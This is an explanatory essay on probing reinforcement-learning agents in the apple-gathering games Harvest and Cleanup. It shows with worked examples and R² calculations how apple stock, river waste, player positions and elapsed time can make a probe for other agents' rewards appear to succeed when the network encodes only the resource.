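# Why probes for other agents' welfare can mislead in Harvest, Cleanup and Melting Pot

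## What are these games, and what would a probe for others' welfare measure?

Harvest and Cleanup are computer games in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to gather apples on a shared grid. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn in a shared environment, use the games to study how cooperation arises or breaks down when each player gains by taking more than the group can sustain. Researchers could also use them to study what agents represent about each other. A trained agent's network produces internal activations at every step, and a researcher can fit a small model, called a probe, to predict from those activations how well the other players are doing. The researcher might take accurate predictions as evidence that the agent has learned to represent other players' welfare.

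"Welfare" here means the rewards that the other players collect in the game. These rewards are a measurable stand-in and don't establish anything about wellbeing in the moral sense. A probe may mislead even about the rewards, mostly because of how the apples grow.

### The rules of Harvest and Cleanup

Harvest and Cleanup are partially observable Markov games. The *state* is everything on the grid at one moment, including where the players stand, which cells carry apples and, in Cleanup, how much of the river is dirty. Each player sees only part of the state, picks an action such as moving, turning or firing a beam, and collects an individual reward. The players' actions and chance together produce the next state. An *episode* is one playthrough, after which the grid resets.

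Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used five players, each with a view of 15 by 15 cells and between 8 and 10 actions. Each baseline agent learned separately to maximise the discounted sum of its own rewards. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a Cleanup grid of 25 by 18 cells with the same viewing window. An agent there sees at most half the map, so other players can gather apples out of its sight.

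An apple is worth 1 in both games. The only other change in reward comes from a fining beam, which subtracts 1 from a player who hits another with it and 50 from the player who is hit.

In Harvest, an eaten apple's chance of growing back depends on how many apples remain nearby. Hughes and colleagues count the apples in the twelve cells within two horizontal or vertical steps of the empty cell. If there are none, the apple never regrows. If there are one, two, or at least three, it regrows with probability 0.005, 0.02 or 0.05 per step, an average wait of 200, 50 or 20 steps if the nearby apples stay unchanged. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

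Suppose a two-by-two block of apples is isolated, with no other place nearby where apples can grow. Once a player has eaten one apple, the empty cell has three neighbouring apples and regrows with probability 0.05 per step. After the second apple is eaten, two cells regrow at 0.02 each, so the block yields 0.04 expected apples per step. After the third, three cells at 0.005 yield 0.015, and after the fourth nothing regrows for the rest of the episode. The *stock* is the number of apples present now, and the *flow* is the expected number of new apples per step. Going from three apples to two reduces the stock by a third and the flow by a fifth, while going from two to one reduces the stock by half and the flow by more than half. A player who takes the last apple gains 1 and ends the flow for everybody. Economists call this a commons dilemma.

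Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which someone must give something up to provide a benefit everyone shares. Apples grow in an orchard, and how fast they grow depends on how clean a river elsewhere on the map is. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40% of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing at 40%. Each episode starts with enough waste to stop growth, so no player earns any reward until someone goes to the river and cleans it, and cleaning itself earns no reward.

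The published growth formula needs some care. Hughes and colleagues write in their main text that waste lowers the growth rate linearly. In the appendix, however, they write that "for a given saturation x of the river" apples spawn with probability 0.125x. If x is the share of the river under waste, this is backwards: apples would grow fastest in the dirtiest river and not at all in a clean one, and cleaning would be self-defeating. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) gives the rule as an equation with its direction plain:

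$$p(F) = p_{\max}\cdot\frac{H_{\text{depletion}} - F}{H_{\text{depletion}} - H_{\text{abundance}}}$$

Here F is the polluted share of the river, H_depletion is the share above which nothing grows, and H_abundance is the share below which growth runs at its maximum. The documentation page *Clean Up*, which covers a third-party port of the version in Melting Pot, a large suite of multi-agent games, lists the original defaults. They are a maximum growth rate of 0.05, a depletion threshold of 0.4 and a restoration threshold of 0. The equation then becomes 0.05 × (0.4 − F) / 0.4, or 0.125 × (0.4 − F). So the 0.125 is right if x means how far the waste is below 40%. Hughes and colleagues do not say this, but it is hard to find another reading that fits both their prose and their number. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) gives the same endpoints. Each orchard location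 has a 0% chance of growth per step when waste covers 40% of the river and a 5% chance when the river is clean.

The same slip appears in *Social diversity and social preferences*, which has apples growing "at a rate inversely related to the cleanliness of a nearby river". The Melting Pot report repeats the phrase, although both add in the same passage that growth stops above a threshold of pollution. A researcher who took the phrase literally would expect the wrong sign for the relation between waste and everybody's rewards.

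Accounts of how waste arrives also differ. In the port, at most one clean river site turns dirty per step, with probability 0.5. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams* describes waste returning at *each* clean cell with probability 50%. On a river with a hundred clean cells, the first rule adds one new patch of waste every two steps on average, while the second adds about fifty in a single step. The faster rule is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that the best joint strategy for six agents has two cleaners, so the paper's description of the rule may be imprecise. Anyone predicting rewards from the condition of the river should take the rule from the code they run.

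### What Melting Pot and SocialJax add

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of more than 50 games and more than 250 test scenarios. It calls the physical game a substrate. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population, which is a set of ready-made players whom the agents under test have never met. Agents may train on the substrate for any length of time, so a scenario tests how they cope with unfamiliar players in a game they know. In one Clean Up scenario (Melting Pot writes the name as two words), three agents under test join four background players who clean and rarely eat. In another, four agents under test play with three background players who eat and never clean.

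The Melting Pot versions of these games use different parameters from the 2018 versions. Commons Harvest, the Melting Pot form of Harvest, has regrowth probabilities of 0, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.025. In the two-by-two block, expected regrowth with one apple left is 12% of what it is with three left, compared with 30% under the rates of Hughes and colleagues, so overharvesting does its damage sooner. (Agapiou and colleagues measure distance in a straight line instead of in steps, but on a grid with radius 2 this gives the same twelve cells.) Clean Up has seven players. Its beam removes any player it hits from the game for 50 steps, whereas Hughes and colleagues used a fine of 50. The agent's view is also smaller, at 11 by 11 cells, with nine rows ahead of the agent and one behind.

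Agapiou and colleagues score agents mainly by the average return of the population under test. As a secondary measure, they suggest the average return of the background players, which would show whether the tested agents harm them. This is a kind of welfare measure, but it measures the effects of behaviour, and an agent can raise or lower other players' rewards without representing those rewards.

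Melting Pot runs on ordinary processors and is slow to train on. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine such environments, including Clean Up and three forms of Commons Harvest, in JAX, a numerical library that runs many copies of a game in parallel on a graphics card. With random actions, the original Clean Up ran at about 2,700 steps per second on their machine, while 4,096 parallel copies of the new version ran at about 610,000 in total. A single copy of the new version is slower than the original, so all of the gain comes from parallelism. They report that training was at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot's baselines. This speed matters for a probing study because a result from one trained network is weak evidence, and many training runs with several kinds of agent soon add up to billions of steps.

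SocialJax also differs from Melting Pot in its input. Its agents receive a grid of numbers in which each kind of object has its own value, while Melting Pot's agents receive an image of 88 by 88 pixels. A network that starts from pixels has to learn to recognize apples, but the SocialJax grid already labels them. So when a probe finds apple counts in a SocialJax agent, they are closer to the raw input than they would be in a Melting Pot agent.

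### Reading a hidden state with a linear probe

Each view shows only part of the map, so an agent benefits from remembering earlier views. A recurrent network provides this memory by carrying a vector of activations, called the *hidden state*, from one step to the next. In the baseline agents of Agapiou and colleagues, a few layers process the image and pass the result to an LSTM, a standard recurrent design, with 128 units. Linear layers then turn the LSTM's output into probabilities for the next action and an estimate of the agent's own future reward. Training therefore pushes the network to represent the agent's *own* prospects in a form that a linear model can read, before anyone probes for the other players' welfare.

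A linear probe predicts a quantity of interest, y, from the activations of a trained network, which is left unchanged. The researcher lets the agent play, records the hidden state h and the value of y at each step, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes as close to y as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on episodes that weren't used for fitting. Researchers usually keep the probe linear so that it does little computation of its own, and whatever it finds was already more or less explicit in the activations.

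The usual score is R², the share of the target's variation that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from always guessing the average. Perfect prediction scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new episodes. An R² of 0.6 means the probe's squared errors total 40% of those from guessing the average.

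Because R² uses squared errors, it gives rare, large rewards a lot of weight. Under the rules of Hughes and colleagues, a single fine of 50 counts for roughly as much as 2,500 apples, so in a population that fines often, R² could mostly measure how well the probe anticipates fines. In Melting Pot's Clean Up, a hit affects reward only by leaving the player without apples for 50 steps, so the same behaviour would give quite a different score.

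A probe may also have nothing to predict. When Guo and colleagues trained agents in Clean Up purely on their own rewards, the average return was 0. The agents didn't clean enough for apples to grow, so other players' rewards were practically constant, and R² is undefined for a constant target. Agapiou and colleagues likewise found that only their prosocial agents, which share reward during training, learned to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. Researchers would like to probe agents that weren't trained on others' rewards, but in Clean Up a group of only such agents tends to earn nothing. One solution is to place a self-interested agent among players who do clean. Harvest is easier, since self-interested agents there at least eat the apples on the map before they run out.

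### Four targets that all go by the name of welfare

At least four quantities could measure how well the others are doing, and they can differ even for a single other player. Let r be that player's reward at step t.

The *current* reward is r itself, the most literal choice. It is mostly zero, because a player eats an apple at only some steps and walks at the rest.

The *smoothed* reward is a running total of a player's rewards in which older rewards count for less. Hughes and colleagues define it as e(t) = γλ·e(t−1) + r(t), where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that controls how quickly past rewards fade. They smoothed the rewards because players eat apples at different times, and comparing rewards step by step would register those timing differences as inequality. They also gave their agents every player's smoothed reward as an observation, which ordinary agents in these games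 do not get.

The *cumulative* reward is everything the player has collected from the start of the episode up to and including the present step. *Return-to-go* is everything it will collect from the present step to the end.

Suppose another player's rewards over a six-step episode are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and γλ is 0.5 to keep the arithmetic short (with real settings, the influence of past rewards would usually fade more slowly).

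| Step | Current | Smoothed | Cumulative | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.375 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.19 | 3 | 1 |

When this player is best off depends on the measure. Current reward is highest at steps 2, 3 and 6, smoothed reward at step 3, and cumulative reward at the last step. Return-to-go is highest at steps 1 and 2, even though the player has eaten nothing by the end of step 1. Over the six steps, the correlation between current reward and return-to-go is only 0.19. The correlation between cumulative reward and return-to-go is −0.85, because within one episode they add up to a fixed total (apart from the present step, which both include). With its sign flipped and its scale adjusted, a perfect readout of what the player has eaten so far would therefore account for 73% of the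 variation in what it has yet to eat.

The choice of target therefore changes what the probe measures. A probe for current reward tests whether the network registers that somebody is eating now. A probe for cumulative reward tests for something like a running tally, which an agent with a partial view could keep only in part. A probe for return-to-go tests for a forecast of future reward. Return-to-go is probably the closest of the four targets to what people mean by another's prospects, but it also depends on how all the agents, including the probed one, will behave from here on.

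With several other players, researchers must also choose whether the probe predicts each player's reward or the average over all of them. The average is easier to handle, but predicting it cannot show whether the network distinguishes a player who is earning a lot from one who is earning nothing.

### Two explanations for the same score

Nobody appears to have published such a probe for these games, but suppose one predicted other players' return-to-go with an R² of 0.6. The network might represent the others' rewards, in which case something in its hidden state tracks those rewards and would keep tracking them if they changed while everything else on the map stayed the same. Or the network might represent something that moves with those rewards, such as the number of apples, the waste in the river, the players' positions or the time left, and the probe converts this into a prediction of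 reward.

The rival explanation is plausible. In Cleanup, each empty orchard cell regrows with probability 0.0375 per step when waste covers 10% of the river, and 0.0125 when it covers 30%. An agent that cares only about its own apples has good reason to track the waste, because it affects whether a walk to the orchard is worth the steps. The same threefold difference in growth affects every other player's food. A probe could therefore predict the others' rewards rather well by scaling the agent's estimate of the waste, even if the network had no representation of the other players.

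In the standard versions of both games, an agent earns reward only through its own play. If it still represented others' rewards, that would be evidence that learning agents can form some concept of others' good without being trained to. If the probe has only detected a representation of the apples, the agent has learned how its own food supply works, and the result gives no reason to think it has formed a concept of others' good.

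## How do apples, depletion, positions and time move with other agents' rewards?

When a player eats an apple, the apple disappears from the map and the player's reward goes up by 1. In Harvest, if nobody fires a fining beam, this ties the group's rewards to a count of apples. Let S(t) be the number of apples on the map after step t, G(t) the number that have grown back by then, and T the last step of the episode. The players together have so far collected

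$$C(t) = S(0) + G(t) - S(t)$$

and from then on they will collect

$$R(t) = S(t) + [G(T) - G(t)] - S(T)$$

Each player's cumulative reward and return-to-go are shares of these totals. The same is true in Cleanup, where G depends on the state of the river.

If the players strip a Harvest map so fast that almost nothing grows back, the terms in G vanish and no apples remain at the end, so R(t) equals S(t) and C(t) equals S(0) − S(t). Within that episode, the apple count has a correlation of +1 with what the players have yet to collect and −1 with what they have already collected. If a group instead eats only as fast as apples grow, S(t) barely changes and both totals depend almost wholly on regrowth, so the apple count correlates with neither. The sign of the correlation between apples and others' rewards therefore depends on the welfare target and on how the group plays.

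### Thirteen cells and a humped curve

Suppose an illustrative patch has 13 cells, all within regrowth distance of each other, with n apples and the regrowth rates of Hughes and colleagues. Their Harvest maps cannot contain such a patch, because at most five cells on a grid can all lie within two steps of one another. The variant HarvestPatch, in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, is closer. Its regrowth radius is 3, and every apple lies within that radius of every other apple in its patch and of none outside. In the illustrative patch, each of the 13 − n empty cells regrows with probability p(n), so the patch yields (13 − n) × p(n) expected apples per step. A group that keeps the patch at n apples by eating only what grows above that number can collect this yield indefinitely.

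| Apples in the patch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected new apples per step | 0 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Group reward over 1,000 steps | 0 | 60 | 220 | 500 | 450 | 300 | 200 | 50 | 0 |

Up to three apples, each extra apple raises the regrowth probability of every empty cell. Beyond three, the probability stays at 0.05, and an extra apple only fills a cell that could have regrown. Sustainable reward therefore rises with the number of apples up to three, then falls. The correlation between the two is 0.96 from zero to three apples and exactly −1 from three to thirteen. Over all fourteen levels, weighted equally, it is −0.30, so a linear fit explains only 9% of the variation in sustainable reward, even though the number of apples determines it completely.

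How hard the group harvests determines which side of the hump a dataset comes from. Agents that overharvest spend most of their time on the left, where more apples now mean more reward for everyone later, while agents that hold back too much are mostly on the right, where a full patch means players are leaving apples uneaten. Melting Pot's slower regrowth rates keep the peak at three apples but halve its height to 0.25, and make the left side steeper relative to the peak. A patch with two apples yields 22% of its peak flow, compared with 44% under Hughes and colleagues' rates.

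Apples close to another player go with a high current reward for that player on both sides of the peak, and its smoothed reward rises over the next few steps. A player surrounded by twelve apples can eat on almost every step for a while, although the patch regrows only 0.05 apples per step at that density. The effect on regrowth takes longer to change anyone's reward, and longest in the emptiest patches. If nobody eats in the meantime, the next apple appears after an average of 2.5 steps when three apples remain, 5 when two remain, and 17 when one remains.

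The left side of the hump exists only because regrowth depends on neighbouring apples. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes Gathering, another apple game, in which apples return on a fixed 25-step timer whatever surrounds them, so a stripped area refills within that time. Fewer apples on the map means more are due to regrow, and overeating leaves no lasting damage for a network to track.

### When a patch dies

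Depletion differs from a low apple count because a patch that reaches zero stays at zero. Three of the illustrative patches with twelve apples between them yield 1.35 new apples per step if each holds four, but only 0.05 if one holds all twelve and the other two are dead. The map-wide stock is the same in both cases, but the future supply differs by a factor of 27. Hughes and colleagues note that their starting maps contain regions joined by a few important apples, so a sustainable group has to avoid eating those apples as well as the last apple in a region.

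When a player takes the last apple, depletion coincides with a high current reward for that player, whose reward drops to zero only afterwards. Smoothed reward falls more slowly. If γλ is 0.95, for example, it takes about 14 steps to halve after the player's final apple. Return-to-go has no such lag because it sums future rewards, so it already reflects the lack of regrowth. The welfare targets therefore disagree most right after a patch dies, when other players' recent rewards can be high even though their future rewards are low.

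Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, tracked depletion as agents learned. For roughly the first 900 training episodes, the agents moved clumsily, apples stayed plentiful, and average reward was close to its peak. Then the agents learned to harvest efficiently. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had acted at random, and they stripped the map by about step 500 of the episode. After that step, every player's current reward and return-to-go were zero. In such episodes, a probe for others' rewards could score well over the whole episode just by telling a bare map from one with apples.

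How much one self-interested agent reduces the other agents' rewards depends on the layout of the map. Guo and colleagues mixed agents that had learned from their own rewards with agents that had learned from the group's total. In Harvest: Open, which has no inner walls, a single self-interested agent severely reduced everyone else's returns by taking the last apples in patches. The other agents had learned to leave more apples unpicked, and they generally held back even more in its presence. In Harvest: Closed, where the apples are in two separate rooms, it took more than one self-interested agent to do comparable harm, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

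### Where the players stand

Players eat apples by stepping on them, so another player's position reveals a good deal about its reward. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes a four-player Harvest in which two players start near the apples and two start farther away. When the agents learned from collective reward, the two that started closer earned more. When they learned with the paper's method, which adjusts learning to even out the returns, all four earned similar amounts. Starting position therefore predicted reward in the first population but hardly at all in the second, even on the same map.

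In HarvestPatch, agents with a stronger preference for others' reward kept farther from the rest of the group. *Social diversity and social preferences* interprets this as a convention of harvesting in separate patches, which keeps several players from emptying one patch together. Players who crowd into a rich patch may all have a high current reward while lowering their return-to-go. Crowding can also directly reduce growth in the version of Harvest that *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) uses, where apples cannot regrow on a tile while a player is standing on it. Two players standing on empty cells of the illustrative patch would cut its flow at three apples from 0.50 to 0.40.

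In Cleanup, agents in the orchard eat the apples, while agents at the river do the cleaning that lets apples grow. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) shows this unusually clearly because its players are language models that write down lessons after each trial. In one group of five copies of the same model, one agent noted that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river. In the same trial, another noted that it had spent 114 steps in or beside the river, cleared 49 cells and eaten nothing. These are the agents' own accounts, but they fit the rules of the game. A network that encoded only which players were in the orchard could distinguish these two players' rewards.

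Such roles can last. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021), agents could pay or fine one another, and the five-player Cleanup groups settled into three harvesters and two cleaners. A player's position then predicts both its current reward and its return-to-go, since the player will probably be in the same place a hundred steps later. But the harvesters paid the cleaners. If the researcher counts those payments as reward, the players at the river are earning too, and position predicts reward less well.

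### One player walks to the river

During a single trip to the river, a player's own reward and others' rewards can move together and then diverge. Suppose the river has 100 cells, 30 of them with waste, the orchard has 100 empty cells, and nobody is cleaning. Under the rules of Hughes and colleagues, the orchard yields 1.25 new apples per step. Then one harvester leaves for the river.

A player that leaves the orchard to clean the river stops earning reward at once. If the walk takes 12 steps and waste keeps arriving at one cell every two steps, 36 cells are dirty by the time the player reaches the river, and the orchard yields only 0.5 apples per step. By then, both the player's reward and everyone else's food supply have fallen. If the player then removes one cell of waste per step, the river gets cleaner by half a cell per step. The orchard is back to 1.25 apples per step 24 steps after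 the player left and reaches 2.5 after 44 steps, but the player has still earned nothing. Had it stayed in the orchard, the waste would have reached 40% after 20 steps and apples would have stopped growing.

The delay differs for each welfare target. Others' current reward doesn't pass its old level until some time after step 24, because the new apples have to grow and the harvesters have to reach them. Smoothed reward rises later still. From the moment the player sets out, others' return-to-go is higher than in an episode where nobody cleans, because it includes the reward from all the apples the trip will produce. So an agent that noticed another player heading for the river would have information about others' future reward well before any of those apples grew.

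The timing of such trips varies between agents. In *Social diversity and social preferences*, agents with a stronger preference for others' reward tended to go to the river while more unharvested apples were still in view. For those agents, an abundance of apples can come just before a period in which they earn no reward. In the version of Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, each shot of the cleaning beam also subtracts 1 from the player's own reward, so the 32 steps of cleaning in the example would bring that reward to −32 while the others' rewards rose.

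### Fewer players, more apples

In Perolat and colleagues' version of Harvest, players have a time-out beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. The shooter loses the time it spent chasing and aiming. A hit in Melting Pot's Clean Up also removes the target from the game.

This beam ended the phase in which the groups stripped the map. From about episode 1,500, agents tagged one another when apples were scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful. The average number of players in the game fell, while total reward and the average time of collection rose to slightly above their levels at the start of training. With fewer players harvesting at once, the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam in a comparable experiment, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. Wu and Silva describe the same three stages in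 their account of this work and stress that the sustainability came from excluding competitors, not from voluntary restraint.

Suppose that six players share the illustrative patch and each eats one apple every ten steps on average, at random times. Together they take 0.6 per step, which is more than the patch can regrow at any stock. Starting from 13 apples, they kill it after about 40 steps and get roughly four apples each. If time-outs keep four of them away, the remaining two take 0.2 per step, which regrowth matches when the patch holds nine apples. The patch will then usually last for the whole 1,000 steps, and each of the two can collect about 100 apples.

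Removing players therefore raises the stock, cuts the removed players' rewards immediately and raises the remaining players' rewards later. If the target is the average reward of all the others, these effects partly cancel. If the probe predicts each player separately, whether a player is in the game becomes a strong predictor of that player's current reward. The benefits may also go mostly to one player. When Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents use the beam, that agent took over a small territory, kept the others out, harvested sustainably and collected more apples than they did.

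The relationship between the number of active players and reward can also reverse between populations, so that more active players go with more reward. Wu and Silva trained agents that formed opinions of each other's conduct and earned extra reward for a good reputation. These groups had more players in the game at an average step than groups without reputations, and they collected more than twice as much per agent, above 110 compared with about 50.

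### Early rewards and late rewards

Unless players fine each other, cumulative reward can only rise during an episode and return-to-go can only fall. Current reward declines when players exhaust the map and stays roughly level when they harvest sustainably. In Cleanup, it starts at zero and rises once somebody has cleaned enough of the river.

Researchers often summarise this with a measure called sustainability, the average time at which players collect their rewards. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) expresses it as a share of the episode, so perfectly even collection gives 0.5. The paper's selfish agents reached only 0.1 in Harvest, which means they collected at most a fifth of their apples in the second half. The number of steps elapsed would then indicate fairly well how much any player had left to gain.

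However, the average time of collection doesn't determine how much players collect. In Wu and Silva's baseline groups, the average fell from about step 480 to about step 260 over training, and reward also fell after an early peak. But among their agents that kept their opinions of others private, separate training runs ended with similar numbers of apples and very different collection times. A clock-like variable would relate differently to others' prospects in each of those runs.

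Time can also give a resource variable the wrong sign. If a Cleanup group starts with a saturated river and gradually cleans it, waste falls over the first part of the episode. Everybody's return-to-go falls too, because fewer steps remain in which to earn. Within the episode, more waste therefore goes with *more* reward to come. Comparing different episodes at the same step would probably show the opposite, since a dirtier river at step 300 means slower apple growth from then on.

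### The agent's own prospects

Each agent learns to estimate its own future reward, and that estimate can also predict other players' rewards because everyone eats from the same supply. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports payoffs for a two-player Harvest. Each player averaged about 0.3 reward per step when both sometimes waited for apples to regrow and never stunned each other, but only about 0.06 when they stunned each other and stripped the map of apples. In data that mixes these two kinds of episode, one player's average reward almost perfectly predicts the other's. A probe could therefore predict the other player's reward fairly well from a network that represented only its own prospects.

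The relation reverses when the players behave differently. The paper treats this game as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who exploits a restrained partner earns more than if both showed restraint, and the partner earns less than if both were greedy. In Cleanup, a player cleaning the river has poor immediate prospects while its work improves everyone else's. Guo and colleagues found that in their version of the game, apples grow only when at least three players cooperate, and that once enough others cooperate, a player earns more by not cleaning.

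How evenly a group shares its rewards also affects how well an agent's own total predicts another player's. *Social diversity and social preferences* reports an equality score, which is 1 if all players earn the same and 0 if one player earns everything. In HarvestPatch, groups of purely self-interested agents scored 0.90. Groups of purely altruistic agents collected more than twice as much in total but scored 0.29, because a few agents ate most of the apples while the rest left apples for them. An agent's own return therefore estimates the others' returns reasonably well in a self-interested group but poorly in an altruistic one.

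It also matters how far ahead the agent's estimate looks. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and Dong and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.95 for each step of delay when their agents learned how to move and harvest. At that rate, a reward 20 steps away counts for 36% of its value, and a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 1%. An estimate discounted this way should follow others' reward over the next few dozen steps more closely than their return-to-go over the rest of the episode. It could still partly predict return-to-go, because a patch that is healthy now tends to be healthy later. When the stock is running down, the estimate falls while others' cumulative reward rises, so the two are negatively correlated.

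### Apple counts as measures of cooperation

Researchers often use resource variables to measure how well agents treat each other. Hughes and colleagues built examples of cooperation in Harvest by preventing some agents from gathering apples in low-density areas, and in Cleanup they measured a player's contribution by the waste it removed. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) likewise defines cooperation in Harvest as avoiding apples in low-density areas. Wu and Silva's agents mark a player down for eating one of the last two apples in view and mark it up for standing next to such an apple and leaving it uneaten. An observer that sees no apples marks down every player in view, including any that did not contribute to the shortage.

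Eccles and colleagues trained agents, called imitators, to match the "niceness" of a self-interested agent playing beside them. In Harvest, each apple an agent eats adds to its niceness the number of other apples within two steps, capped at three, and apples eaten earlier count for less. The cap follows the growth rule. In the illustrative patch, eating an apple when at least four are present scores 3 and raises the flow by 0.05, because it frees a cell. Eating one of the last three scores 2 and cuts the flow by 0.28. So niceness does track something that matters to the other players. But by this formula an agent that eats nothing scores zero, while one that eats constantly in dense areas scores high. Niceness therefore rises with the agent's own reward even when nobody else gains anything.

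A second kind of imitator learned to estimate how much another agent's action changed the imitator's own expected future reward, and used this as its measure of the action's niceness. It then applied the same estimate to its own actions, assuming that the players' situations were symmetrical. Both kinds of imitator made Harvest groups more productive than selfish groups, but the neighbour count gave higher returns and better sustainability with less training. The neighbour count is therefore a convenient shortcut for training cooperative agents, but it complicates the interpretation of a probe because it shows a count of apples serving in place of a measure of social effect.

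The number of apples left on the map does not always match the effect on other agents' rewards. Guo and colleagues use this number to measure cooperation in Harvest, and they report it alongside returns for several kinds of agent. The altruistic agents below are trained on a target that favours the others' share of reward, while the common-reward agents each receive the group's total.

| Agents in Harvest: Open | Apples left | Return |
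|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 0.91 | 67 |
| Common reward | 23.68 | 420 |
| Altruistic | 37.67 | 255 |

The altruistic agents left 59% more apples than the common-reward agents and earned 39% less. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents may avoid picking apples so that others can have them, and that in extreme cases nobody picks any. As in the illustrative patch, reward across the three rows rises and then falls as more apples are left, and the altruistic agents are past the peak, where uneaten apples are a loss. The apple counts and returns come from separate tables and may not describe exactly the same training runs, but altruistic agents also left more apples and earned less than common-reward agents in the two other Harvest maps. A probe fitted on the first two kinds of agent to convert apples into welfare would rate the altruistic group as the best off.

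The signs in the table below hold within a single episode, for a Harvest group that is using up its apples or a Cleanup group that is cleaning a saturated river. Smoothed reward has the same sign as current reward but lags behind it.

| Variable | Delay | Current reward | Cumulative reward | Return-to-go | When the sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples near other players | None for eating; about 2 to 17 steps for regrowth | + | − | + | Return-to-go: negative between groups that keep patches fuller than the regrowth peak |
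| Dead patches | None for return-to-go; later for current reward | − | + | − | Current reward: positive for the player who takes the last apple, on that step |
| Waste in the river | Tens of steps | − | − | + | Return-to-go: negative between episodes at the same step |
| Another player in the orchard (that player's reward) | A few steps | + | + | + | When players swap places or harvesters pay cleaners |
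| Number of active players | None for removed players; longer for the stock | + | No fixed sign | − if the full group would overharvest | Return-to-go: positive when the players show restraint |
| Steps elapsed | None | − in Harvest, + early in Cleanup | + | − | Cumulative reward and return-to-go: only through fines |
| The agent's own expected reward | Depends on its discounting | + | − | + | Current reward and return-to-go: negative when the agent cleans for others or shuts them out |

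## Why can a probe succeed when the network encodes only the resource?

If others' rewards rise and fall with the stock of apples, a linear probe can predict those rewards by multiplying the network's estimate of the stock by a constant. Let S be the stock and W the other players' reward, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. This correlation is high but plausible, because stock and return-to-go correlate almost perfectly within an episode when a Harvest group strips its map of apples. Suppose the network encodes S exactly and nothing else that helps predict W.

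The probe can then only predict W as some multiple a of S. Its mean squared error is

$$E[(W - aS)^2] = 1 - 2a(0.9) + a^2$$

The mean squared error is smallest at a = 0.9, where it equals 0.19. Because W has variance 1, the probe's R² is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. More generally, R² is the square of the correlation.

The researcher then runs the probe, without retraining it, on data in which S and W are independent. The probe still predicts 0.9S. Because its predictions are now uncorrelated with W, its mean squared error is the variance of W plus the variance of the predictions, 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. R² is therefore −0.81, which is worse than guessing the average of W every time.

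New data might weaken the correlation without removing it. If it falls from 0.9 to r, the same probe scores 1.8r − 0.81. This score is zero at r = 0.45 and −2.43 at r = −0.9, a reversal that could occur among groups that keep their patches fuller than the regrowth peak. At r = 0.6 the score is still 0.27, although the network encodes no information about W beyond what can be inferred from the stock. A positive score on partly decorrelated data is therefore weak evidence that a network represents others' rewards.

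### A network that encodes both

Suppose instead that the network encodes S exactly and also carries a noisy signal of the others' reward, V = W + ε, where the noise ε has variance 1 and is unrelated to everything else. On its own, V would allow an R² of 0.5. The probe now predicts aS + bV, and the best weights leave an error that is uncorrelated with both inputs:

$$a + 0.9b = 0.9$$
$$0.9a + 2b = 1$$

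The solution is a ≈ 0.76 and b ≈ 0.16. The weight on V is small because S accounts for all but 0.19 of the variance of W, and V contains the remainder plus noise of variance 1. The best weight is therefore 0.19 / (0.19 + 1), or about 0.16. In ordinary play this probe scores 0.84, compared with 0.81 for a probe of a network that encodes only the stock. A researcher could easily mistake that gap for variation between training runs.

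The unchanged probe does badly on data where S and W are independent. Its R² is −0.30, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.96 with the stock and about 0.20 with W. If the researcher fits a new probe to the same network on the independent data, the best weights become 0 on S and 0.5 on V, and the correlation with W rises to 0.71.

The table adds two networks with cleaner signals of W. "Transfer" means testing the original probe unchanged on the independent data, and "refitting" means training a new probe on that data.

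| What the network encodes | Weight on stock | Weight on W signal | R², ordinary play | R², transfer | Correlation with W, transfer | R², refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock only | 0.90 | none | 0.81 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Stock, and W with noise variance 1 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.84 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Stock, and W with noise variance 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Stock and W, both exactly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

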